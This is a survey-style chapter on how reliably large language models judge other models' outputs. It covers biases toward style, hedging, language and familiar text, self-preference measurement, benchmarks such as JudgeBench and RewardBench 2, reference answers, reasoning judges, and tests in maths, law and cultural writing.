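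The judges of the essays had instructions not to deduct marks for slang, so their deductions went against the rubric, though a teacher might reasonably make them because register is part of good essay writing. But turning an argument into slang can also weaken it, for instance by losing a qualification, and the human marks don't account for this because they were given for each question, not for each rewrite. Each figure rests on only 20 essays, and both judges are open models from 2024.

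### Non-native and hesitant prose in front of newer judges

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested more recent models on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper as two pairs of versions, one pair resembling native and non-native academic English and the other sounding confident and hesitant. Six models then reviewed every version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. The table shows how often three of them rated one version higher than its counterpart. The remaining pairs were ties.

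| Reviewer | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Hesitant higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |

None of the six reviewers reliably preferred native or non-native writing. They could detect the difference but didn't normally count it. When told to give substantial weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude and 2.2 for Gemini. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native-like English, so the models may be fairer than people on this point.

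This doesn't overturn the essay result, because "non-native" describes different writing in the two studies. The rewritten papers had a narrower vocabulary and plainer constructions, but they were grammatical and fit to publish, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would treat a student who drops articles or writes "u gotta".

The confidence result is much stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their hesitant version. Most of this gap seems to be a penalty for hedging, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe it as a reward for confident rhetoric. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and all six reviewers rated them below the originals. Only two of the six reliably rated the confident versions above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident papers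 also lowered the scores more consistently than removing emphatic words did.

It's debatable whether hedging is only style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* treated deleting "may" as a change of content, so a judge that ignored it failed the test. Here the researchers treat a similar edit as style and fail judges that react to it. Neither treatment is right for every hedge. A paper that says it "appears" to find an effect claims less than one that says it finds the effect, and a reviewer can reasonably rate it lower. But if a method does preserve the content of a text, describing it as "seeking to preserve" that content only makes the paper sound less confident.

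### The same comparison in Chinese

An answer's language can also make it unfamiliar. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) translated all 419 comparisons in LLMBar into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges (GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) compared the answers in each version. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts changed from the English version.

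Some of that is ordinary instability, since swapping the order of the two English answers changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku's verdicts, nearly as many as translating them into Chinese (14.2%). But random changes should correct about as many verdicts as they spoil, and all four judges were most accurate in English. In Chinese, their accuracy fell by 2.7 points (DeepSeek) to 6.0 points (GPT-4.1 Mini).

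To separate a preference for English from lower accuracy in Chinese, Yin showed the judges the better answer in English next to its Chinese translation. They called it a tie between 82.3% and 97.5% of the time, and when they picked a winner, it was more often the Chinese version. So the judges had no general preference for English, but they seem to have been worse at recognising the better answer in other forms.

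The translations may also explain some of the changed verdicts. GPT-4.1 Mini was told to preserve every mistake when translating, but it could easily have corrected an error that made one answer worse. The checks on the translations were mechanical, looking for problems such as missing numbers, and they flagged 19 items. With those items removed, the judges still changed 9.1% to 13.8% of their verdicts.

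Chinese is also a favourable case, because models have plenty of Chinese text to learn from. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 25 languages in which judges' verdicts on parallel texts often disagreed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges in a large archive of language-technology papers, but only 33 of them use the judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. It also found a tendency to trust the judges too much in these settings.

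### Scientific ideas with and without the hype

Researchers who use AI to generate ideas often use an LLM judge to choose which ones to pursue. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests such judges with a benchmark called SciStyleBench. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each of 600 ideas taken from conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, making the idea sound wordier, grander, more certain or more novel. Others changed the content by removing substance, adding a logical flaw or supplying useful detail. A few changed both, for example by describing an idea with no substance in visionary language.

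The benchmark's style bias index compares a restyled version with a plain version and a simple paraphrase. If $J$ is the judge's score, the index averages

$$\left|(J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\right| = \left|J_{\text{styled}} - J_{\text{para}}\right|$$

The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the scores for the restyled version and the paraphrase. It came to 0.566 points for the four general-purpose judges. Because the index ignores direction, it doesn't show whether the judges reward or penalize hype, and random variation in the scores also increases it. The largest gap, 1.185 points, was in clarity, where a wordy version may well deserve a different score.

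The direct contests are more informative. When a strong idea in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, the judges scored the strong one higher only 55.4% of the time. Even when the weaker version didn't have the more persuasive language, they scored the version with more substance higher only 50.4% of the time. These results are poor, though not quite equivalent to coin tosses, because ties count as failures.

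Judges varied widely around these averages. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B scored the strong idea above the dressed-up weak one 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% of the time. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when it could see literature from the same field. But it never scored a better idea above a worse one, much like the hypothetical judge that gives every answer an 8.

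Style also affected which ideas the judges would have selected. Ji and colleagues rewrote all 600 ideas in the same style, ranked them again and compared this ranking with that of the plain versions. On average, 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top 30 changed. The changes may be greater in a real pool, which mixes plain and hyped ideas. Some of the changes could be justified, though, because human annotators judged the most heavily hyped versions equal in quality to the originals in only 82.5% of cases.

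As in the essay test, asking the judges to allow for style didn't help, and the style bias index stayed at about 0.58. Warning the judges about each idea's style, as labelled by a small separate model, worked better. The share of strong ideas that beat hyped weak ones rose from 55.4% to 89.9%, although the index fell only to 0.501. So the warnings mainly helped the judges notice weak content. It's unclear how well this would work on kinds of hype that the labelling model wasn't trained on.

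### The familiarity hypothesis

Several of these effects may occur because judges favour text that is predictable to them. Language models learn by predicting text, and Jadhav and colleagues point out that most of the training text is formal. Slang would then lower an answer's score because it is less common in the training text, or appears there mostly in low-quality writing.

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens the probability $p_i$, then

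$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on that text. If it gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists mostly of tokens the model rated as likely. A judge that scores predictable text higher would therefore favour its own answers, even without recognising them as its own.

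Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, then compared the choices of six early open models with those of human voters. Most of the models tended to choose the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and four did so clearly more than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most of the models treated their own answers much like other answers, which suggests they were responding to predictability rather than authorship.

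This is still a correlation. Predictable answers may also be more fluent, and the judges may give fluency more weight than the voters did. A firmer test would change only an answer's perplexity, which is hard to do. The language test also doesn't fully fit the hypothesis, because English is presumably at least as familiar to those judges as Chinese, but they didn't favour it.

If the hypothesis is right, a judge will also favour models that write like it does. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a related problem called preference leakage. Developers often train new models on text that other models wrote. If the judge or a close relative of it wrote that text, the new model picks up its habits, and the judge may then overrate the result. Choosing a judge that isn't one of the models being compared is therefore sensible, but it doesn't fully prevent the problem.

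### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses beyond what their quality justifies. This excess is difficult to isolate because a strong model's answers are usually better than a weak model's, so the strong model should usually prefer its own.

Wataoka and colleagues used human votes to allow for this. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 cases). When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time (118 of 278). This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models they tested.

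But a judge with no bias could get a similar score. Suppose that GPT-4's answers are better in 95% of the pairs, and that voters pick the worse answer 10% of the time. Voters then choose GPT-4 in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the pairs, and a flawless judge, which always picks the better answer, agrees with 99.4% of those votes. Voters choose the rival in the other 14%, but most of those votes are mistakes, so the flawless judge agrees with only 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14 = 32.1% of them. Its "bias" is 0.67, higher than GPT-4's.

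These assumptions are plausible. Two voters with that error rate would agree 82% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues measured 81% agreement on MT-Bench. The real voters chose GPT-4 in 88% of the pairs. The 0.52 isn't good evidence that GPT-4 was unfair, though none of this proves that it was fair.

Later studies used other standards of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' grades with separate "gold" judgments. It found that Qwen2.5-72B may have scored its own answers highly because they were better, and that larger models were less biased.

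In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found another problem that good reference judgments don't solve. A model that gets a maths problem wrong is also poorly equipped to judge other answers to it. If it then prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, it may simply be unable to tell which is right. To test this, they reran four earlier studies and replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own wrong answer compared with the other model's.

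Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference went beyond the support that judges gave to other models' wrong answers. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9% of being better, 4.7 points less than it gave to other models' wrong answers. Some of the self-preference was real, however. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers.

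Roytburg and colleagues, who counted only the questions that the judge itself had got wrong, found that larger models tended to show more self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* found the opposite, but the results may be compatible. A large model makes few mistakes, so it can strongly favour its own wrong answers and still have a small bias on average. Fewer mistakes also mean less data on large models, and the MATH-500 result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 wrong answers.

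Most of those models are now old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer ones on 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first graded every answer from 0 to 10, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their average grades were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The team counted how often the model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between two other models' answers.

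Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had little preference either way. At one extreme, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%. At the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. A model's bias had no clear relationship to the quality of its answers.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a certain length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the one to choose, and only one of them can win in both orders. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a consistent verdict, whatever style the judge favors. If LongCat writes chatty answers and favors chatty answers in general, the whole effect counts as self-preference.

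It would help to know how often the other 19 judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs. If they chose them just as often, LongCat simply writes answers that judges like. The evidence for equal quality is also weak. The two graders' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap that separated "equal" from "unequal". Three human experts agreed with the classification in 79.8% of the hard cases, which is decent, but some answers classified as equal may still have differed in quality.

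The study shows that not all judges favour their own responses. An evaluator who assumes they all do, and corrects for it, would make the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate.

### Human and model answers to the same questions

If judges prefer familiar text, they should score model-written answers higher than equally good human ones. Large gaps of this kind are easy to find but hard to interpret. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for an Estonian school exam, and a GPT-based grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points. The same grader gave the students' essays an average of 18.2, while human graders gave them 13.95. The grader may have favored familiar prose, or GPT-4.1 may write better exam essays than most of the students.

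AI help probably impresses people too. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), LLM-based ratings of university application essays rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially for international applicants. Those ratings partly reflect human judgment, because the researchers had calibrated them on the grades of five admissions officers, with a correlation of 70%.

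Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, made a better comparison by having human experts grade both kinds of answer. They collected 224 student solutions to 14 high-school exam problems and had various models write another 224 in the role of a student. Four judges then graded all of them using the official solutions and marking schemes. The table shows how often each judge's mark differed from the experts' by at least two points.

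| Judge | Students' solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Ambiguous marking schemes don't explain these errors. When a second person regraded 50 of the students' solutions, the marks matched exactly 82% of the time and were never two points apart.

The students' work was messier, which may have made it harder for the judges to grade. To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 solutions that the judge had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard style, keeping the logic. The judge was still at least two points out on 88.9% of them and gave the exact mark on only 2.8%. Even this small improvement may be partly luck, since the team chose solutions with wrong first grades, and some second grades would have been closer anyway. The main difficulty therefore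 seems to be the students' reasoning and not how they wrote it down.

A second test also suggests that the reasoning was unfamiliar. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, flawed solutions one step at a time and measured the highest probability it assigned to any token in the next step. The average was 0.33 for model-written solutions and 0.11 for students' solutions. Rewriting the students' steps in a standard style lowered it to 0.06, so tidier prose didn't make the reasoning more predictable. The measure is crude, because a short step has fewer tokens that could match the model's prediction, but the perplexity results were consistent with it.

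Software transcribed the students' handwritten solutions and translated them into English, which may have introduced errors that the model-written solutions didn't have. The team removed the samples where such errors seemed likely to affect the grade.

These results support only part of the familiarity hypothesis. Unfamiliar reasoning seems to have made the students' grades less accurate without making them consistently lower, as it would have if judges simply marked down whatever they found surprising. When the researchers examined 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's worst errors, they found that the judge had often been too generous. In the largest group, of 26 cases, it tended to give undeserved partial credit after a calculation mistake, and in another 20 it was too forgiving of gaps in the logic.

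## Can a judge recognise a correct answer?

*RealMath-Eval* shows that a judge can miss mistakes in exam solutions even when it has the official solution. Sensitivity tests measure how often this happens, and the cleanest ones compare a correct response with a wrong one that looks as similar as possible.

### Right and wrong answers from one model

*JudgeBench*, which a team led by UC Berkeley researchers released in 2024, is built this way. The team took hard questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. It dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, it paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. It also threw out answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their format. This left 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on programming.

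One model wrote both answers, so the judge can't easily pick the right one by style or by recognising its own writing. The mistakes are realistic because a strong model made them without being asked to.

As a judge, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it only had to name the better answer, and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, where the judge writes its own answer first. The team called this performance just slightly better than random guessing.

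That description slightly understates GPT-4o's performance. The team ran every pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a failure. A judge that tossed a coin would be right in both orders on 25% of the pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. So GPT-4o did much better than guessing, but on about half of the pairs it either chose the wrong answer or didn't settle on one.

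The same scoring rule complicates the comparison with reward models. A small reward model from Skywork scored 62.3%, against 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, the general model it was built on. But a reward model scores each answer separately, so its verdict can't change with their order, and its chance level really is 50%. Some of its 21-point lead must come from the scoring rule.

### The scores in 2026

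Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran much newer judges on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases in six areas, including factuality, maths and safety (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). The judge usually picks the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25% of the time. In one area, however, several answers are equally valid, and the judge must rank all of them above the invalid ones (*FastGuide*, 2026). Subramanian used a sample of 300 best-of-four cases.

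| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

The best judges now get about one in 19 JudgeBench pairs wrong, and about one in nine RewardBench 2 cases. Part of the improvement since 2024 comes from more lenient scoring, because Subramanian averaged the judge's probabilities over both answer orders instead of marking it wrong whenever its two verdicts conflicted. But that can't explain most of the rise in accuracy from the fifties to the nineties, so judges have become much better at recognising correct answers.

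JudgeBench may have little room left to show differences between the strongest models. Subramanian cites another team's score of 93.1% for GPT-6, the same as for GPT-5.6. With 350 pairs, chance can move a score in this range by more than 2 points either way. A few of the remaining errors could also be mistakes in the answer key. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

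The bigger limitation is that all of the wrong answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. JudgeBench also includes 270 pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. In Subramanian's tests, four typed decision models also did 5 to 9 points worse on the Claude pairs. Opus 5.5's score of 94.7% therefore shows that it can catch an older model's errors. It would probably score much lower on pairs built from its own errors, and people evaluating new models mostly need judges for answers of that kind.

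### When the judge can't answer the question itself

A judge's lower accuracy on its own pairs suggests that a model judges answers about as well as it solves the questions itself. JudgeBench tested this by having four models answer the questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly.

The team kept only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so its solving score had to be middling. This makes the match with its judging score less impressive. Judging and solving also have different chance levels, so equal percentages don't mean that the two tasks are equally hard.

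Krumdick and colleagues have better evidence, because they separated the questions each judge could answer from those it couldn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions. Experts then graded six models' responses to these and to 40 corrected MT-Bench questions. Five of the six models also served as judges.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

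$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5, so 93% agreement gives a kappa of 0.86 and 58% agreement gives 0.16. These are three of the judges on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response:

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
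|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Phi 4 judged no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. The expert's reference brought Phi 4 back up to 0.75 and GPT-4o to 0.83 on the same questions, so the models struggled mainly because they lacked the answer, not because the questions would be hard for any judge.

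The table also shows the risk of letting a judge write its own reference. The reference helps if it is correct, but a wrong one adds nothing and may do harm, and the evaluator usually doesn't know whether it is correct.

### How far a reference moves the verdict

Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately gave the judges wrong references. People edited the experts' solutions to reach a wrong final answer while keeping the style. The team then had the judges mark single responses as correct or incorrect, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across all five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with the expert's reference and 0.21 with the wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question had no clear effect.

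A wrong reference lowered kappa most on questions the judge had answered correctly itself, from 0.56 to 0.22. Judges sometimes identified the reference as wrong and rejected it, but not often enough to prevent this drop.

The experts don't have to write every reference. When the references were GPT-4o answers that people had checked and found correct, kappa rose to 0.61, most of the way to the 0.69 reached with references the experts wrote.

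These judges are from 2024, but references still help the cheaper judges of 2026. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference per question, then asked 14 decision models whether each response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B, the weakest of them, went from 66.6% to 88.0%, and eleven of the others reached at least 90.3%. GPT-5.6 supplies most of the competence here, since the small model only has to compare two answers. This saves money when there are many responses to one question. Picking the best of 16 responses cost half a cent per question with the decision model Jev and a GPT-5.6 reference, compared with about 8 cents when GPT-5.6 did all the judging with reasoning.

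On RewardBench 2, the same method lowered the scores of several of the strongest decision models. For example, d1-ultra fell from 86.7% to 79.1%. This is probably because much of RewardBench 2 has no final answer to compare. A good refusal of a dangerous request can take many forms, and so can an answer that stays on topic. Grading each response separately instead of side by side may also account for part of the drop. Either way, a reference helps much less with open-ended work than with questions that have one right answer.

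### When checking is easier than solving

There is a good argument that a judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem to recognise a correct answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, JudgeBench points out that a judge is given both candidate answers and only has to identify the right one.

The argument holds for tasks where a judge can tell from the response itself that the answer is wrong. On JudgeBench's maths questions, GPT-4o solved 58.9% but judged 75.0% correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% and judged 64.3%. A chatbot's solution to a maths problem usually includes its working, so the judge can find a false step without knowing the correct answer.

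In programming, by contrast, all four models were better at writing a correct program than at spotting one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% correctly. There were only 42 programming pairs, but the pattern makes sense, because a faulty program may look fine and fail only on an input that nobody has written down. The judge has to think of that input and trace what happens. Checking becomes easy if the judge can run the program on good tests.

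Long proofs are somewhere in between. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son and colleagues found that judges gave correct solutions somewhat higher marks than wrong ones, even on research-level problems that the judges almost never solved. Judges therefore have some ability to check solutions to problems they can rarely solve, but the gap between the marks shrank sharply as the problems got harder.

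Newer models can also struggle to find the faulty step in a long argument. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on a hard-reasoning benchmark that grades the model's verdict on each step. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 73.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Choosing the better of two complete answers is easier, because the judge can be right without knowing exactly where the worse one went wrong.

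### Judges that reason before grading

Earlier evidence on reasoning was mixed, because asking an ordinary model to explain itself before scoring sometimes made its scores less informative. Models trained to reason at length before they answer have a clearer advantage, which seems to be largest when the judge has to work something out. In Subramanian's results, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench, but only from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar, where the judge mostly has to check whether an answer followed the instructions.

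Reasoning can also make up for a model's small size. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on JudgeBench. The smaller model can run on a laptop, but a typical verdict there took 117 seconds. The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because Subramanian ran the reasoning version with the responses in only one order.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off, using the original RewardBench. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Giving the model seven solved examples instead of turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation.

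Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts more consistent. They stayed the same 91.3% of the time when the answers were swapped, up from 83.4%, and 83.5% of the time when another model padded the worse answer, up from 73.9%.

That still leaves one verdict in six changing after padding. On the hardest chat comparisons it was more than one in four, even with reasoning. Other failures remained too:

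- The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat comparisons and on safety, so reasoning did nothing useful for it there.
- On safety, a written rubric took the 4-billion-parameter model to 95.3%, while reasoning took it only to 87.7%. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, and the judge can't deduce a policy that nobody has shown it.
- Larger reasoning models can still depend on the order of the answers. *JudgePanel* (2026) includes a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that gave consistent verdicts on only 72% of JudgeBench pairs, and consistently correct ones on 53%.

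A judge doesn't always need to reason in writing before it gives a verdict. The decision model d1-ultra, which writes nothing before its verdict, came within 2 points of Opus 5.5 on RewardBench 2. It was 10 points behind on JudgeBench, where the judge more often has to work out the answer.

### Testing a solution by its consequences

If a judge can't tell whether a solution is right, an evaluator can test whether the solution is useful. Son and colleagues call their version of this test consequence-based utility. A model reads a candidate solution to a hard problem and then tries to solve related problems whose answers are known. If the candidate contains the right method, the model should do better on the related problems.

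One problem asks for a sum for a symmetry group called D₈. The correct answer is 11,504, the number of objects called left cells. One wrong solution sets the problem up properly but counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A related problem asks for the same sum for another group, E₇. A model that imitates the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again, and this time the evaluator can see that the result is wrong.

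The score of a candidate $C$ is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j(C)$$

where $N$ is the number of related problems and $a_j(C)$ is the share of attempts at problem $j$ that succeed after the model has read $C$. If the model solves two related problems in 70% and 50% of its attempts, the candidate's utility is 0.6.

Son and colleagues compared this method with ordinary judging by the same models, using the same number of runs for each. The method raised the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one by 8 percentage points to 79.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, but by only 2 points with Qwen3-235B. It also scored far fewer incorrect solutions above the average for their problem: at most 14% with any of the four models, compared with more than half when Qwen3-235B was an ordinary judge.

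When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the human expert's correct solution scored higher than the average wrong one on only 48.6% of the problems. Scoring by utility instead raised this to 82.9%. Son and colleagues suggest that judges overrate the wordy, conventional layout of AI solutions and underrate mathematicians' terse style, which would mean that the judges reward surface conformity over competence.

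Part of this may be because some of the experts' solutions were only sketches or pointers to published results, while the rubric asked for complete and rigorous ones, so a judge could reasonably mark them down. Utility also had an advantage with these solutions, because the same experts designed the related problems to reuse the key idea.

The team then examined 112 wrong solutions with above-average judge scores but below-average utility scores. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need in order to check the solution, 69% contained an outright error in reasoning, and 31% relied on a named theorem or "known result" without showing that it applied.

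The method has a narrow range of use. It needs related problems with trustworthy answers, and the team paid authors about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. The related problems also have to be the right difficulty, because a model that can solve them unaided will do so whatever is in its prompt. On easier contest problems, ordinary judging ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for this method. The judges were also open models that newer ones have since surpassed, and a stronger judge would probably need the method only on harder problems.

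### Legal judgments that looked right

Unlike maths problems, legal writing often doesn't even have a final answer to compare. The quality of a legal judgment depends on whether the cited law exists, applies to the facts and supports the decision.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment in a case it hadn't seen before. The official examiners graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. In the table, the examiners' mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

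| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three drafts, while GPT-4o passed them easily. The examiners found that the models had misapplied provisions and cited some that don't exist. GPT-4.1 also invented a legal issue that wasn't in the case. Yet its draft looked so professional that the examiners at first thought it was sound.

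GPT-4o seems to have given high scores to nearly everything, which is closer to the agreeableness bias found in the programming study than to a preference for fluent writing. Fluency may explain the scores it gave GPT-4.1 and Claude. But it also gave 85 points, including the same 8 out of 10 for language, to a draft by Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, that the examiners found almost incomprehensible. A judge that rewarded fluency would have scored Bielik well below the other two.

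The correct analysis didn't help as much as the references in the finance study, presumably because a judge needs legal skill to see when an argument departs from it in a way that matters. The experiment is tiny, with three drafts and one judge from 2024. The examiners probably also knew they were grading AI, which may have made them stricter, but strictness alone can hardly explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on the use of legal provisions.

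Later work suggests that the flat marks aren't inevitable. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four LLM judges graded 23 models on 74 questions at the level of a magistrate's exam, and the averages ran from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10. The judges separated the models, though the wide spread doesn't prove that human examiners would agree with the order. *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in court judgments. Explicit reasoning improved their results substantially. Supplying the relevant statutes brought no further gain and sometimes made the results worse, so applying the law is apparently a bigger obstacle than access to it.

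### Where current judges track competence

Current judges are most trustworthy when a question has a definite answer that they can work out or that someone has checked for them. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its own answers to science questions right or wrong, and GPT-5.5 marked them again. They disagreed on 1 answer out of 1,111, which GPT-5.5 marked right and Gemini marked wrong. There was no sign that Gemini favoured itself. Two judges can share a mistake, but these two marked fewer than half of the answers correct, so they weren't simply passing everything.

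Even on such questions, presentation has some influence. RM-Bench, another benchmark in Subramanian's study, varies how elaborate the correct and incorrect answers are. GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. A judge with this weakness can still be right most of the time, but it will favour systems whose wrong answers are more elaborate.

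For long proofs and legal arguments, a judge's approval is weaker evidence of correctness, because one bad step can invalidate the whole argument and the judge may miss that step. It therefore matters a lot whether the judge is clearly more capable than the author. A high mark from a weaker judge mainly shows that the argument has no error obvious enough for that judge to catch.

Judges are also unreliable when the standard is something people know from experience but rarely write down. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in AI-written stories, ideas and advice. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals.

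The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51 on a scale where 1 means finding every error and raising no false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. The Gemini and GPT scores may be inflated, because earlier versions of both had proposed some of the errors that the native speakers then confirmed. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted on their own. Giving the judges descriptions and examples of each type of error helped them detect the subtler ones.

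## What an overall grade is made of

When a judge spots a single factual error in a friendly, well-organised answer, its overall grade still depends on how it weighs accuracy against everything else. Reversal rates for single features, such as lists or a professional tone, show that a feature can change a verdict, but they don't show how much weight the judge gives that feature relative to a mistake.

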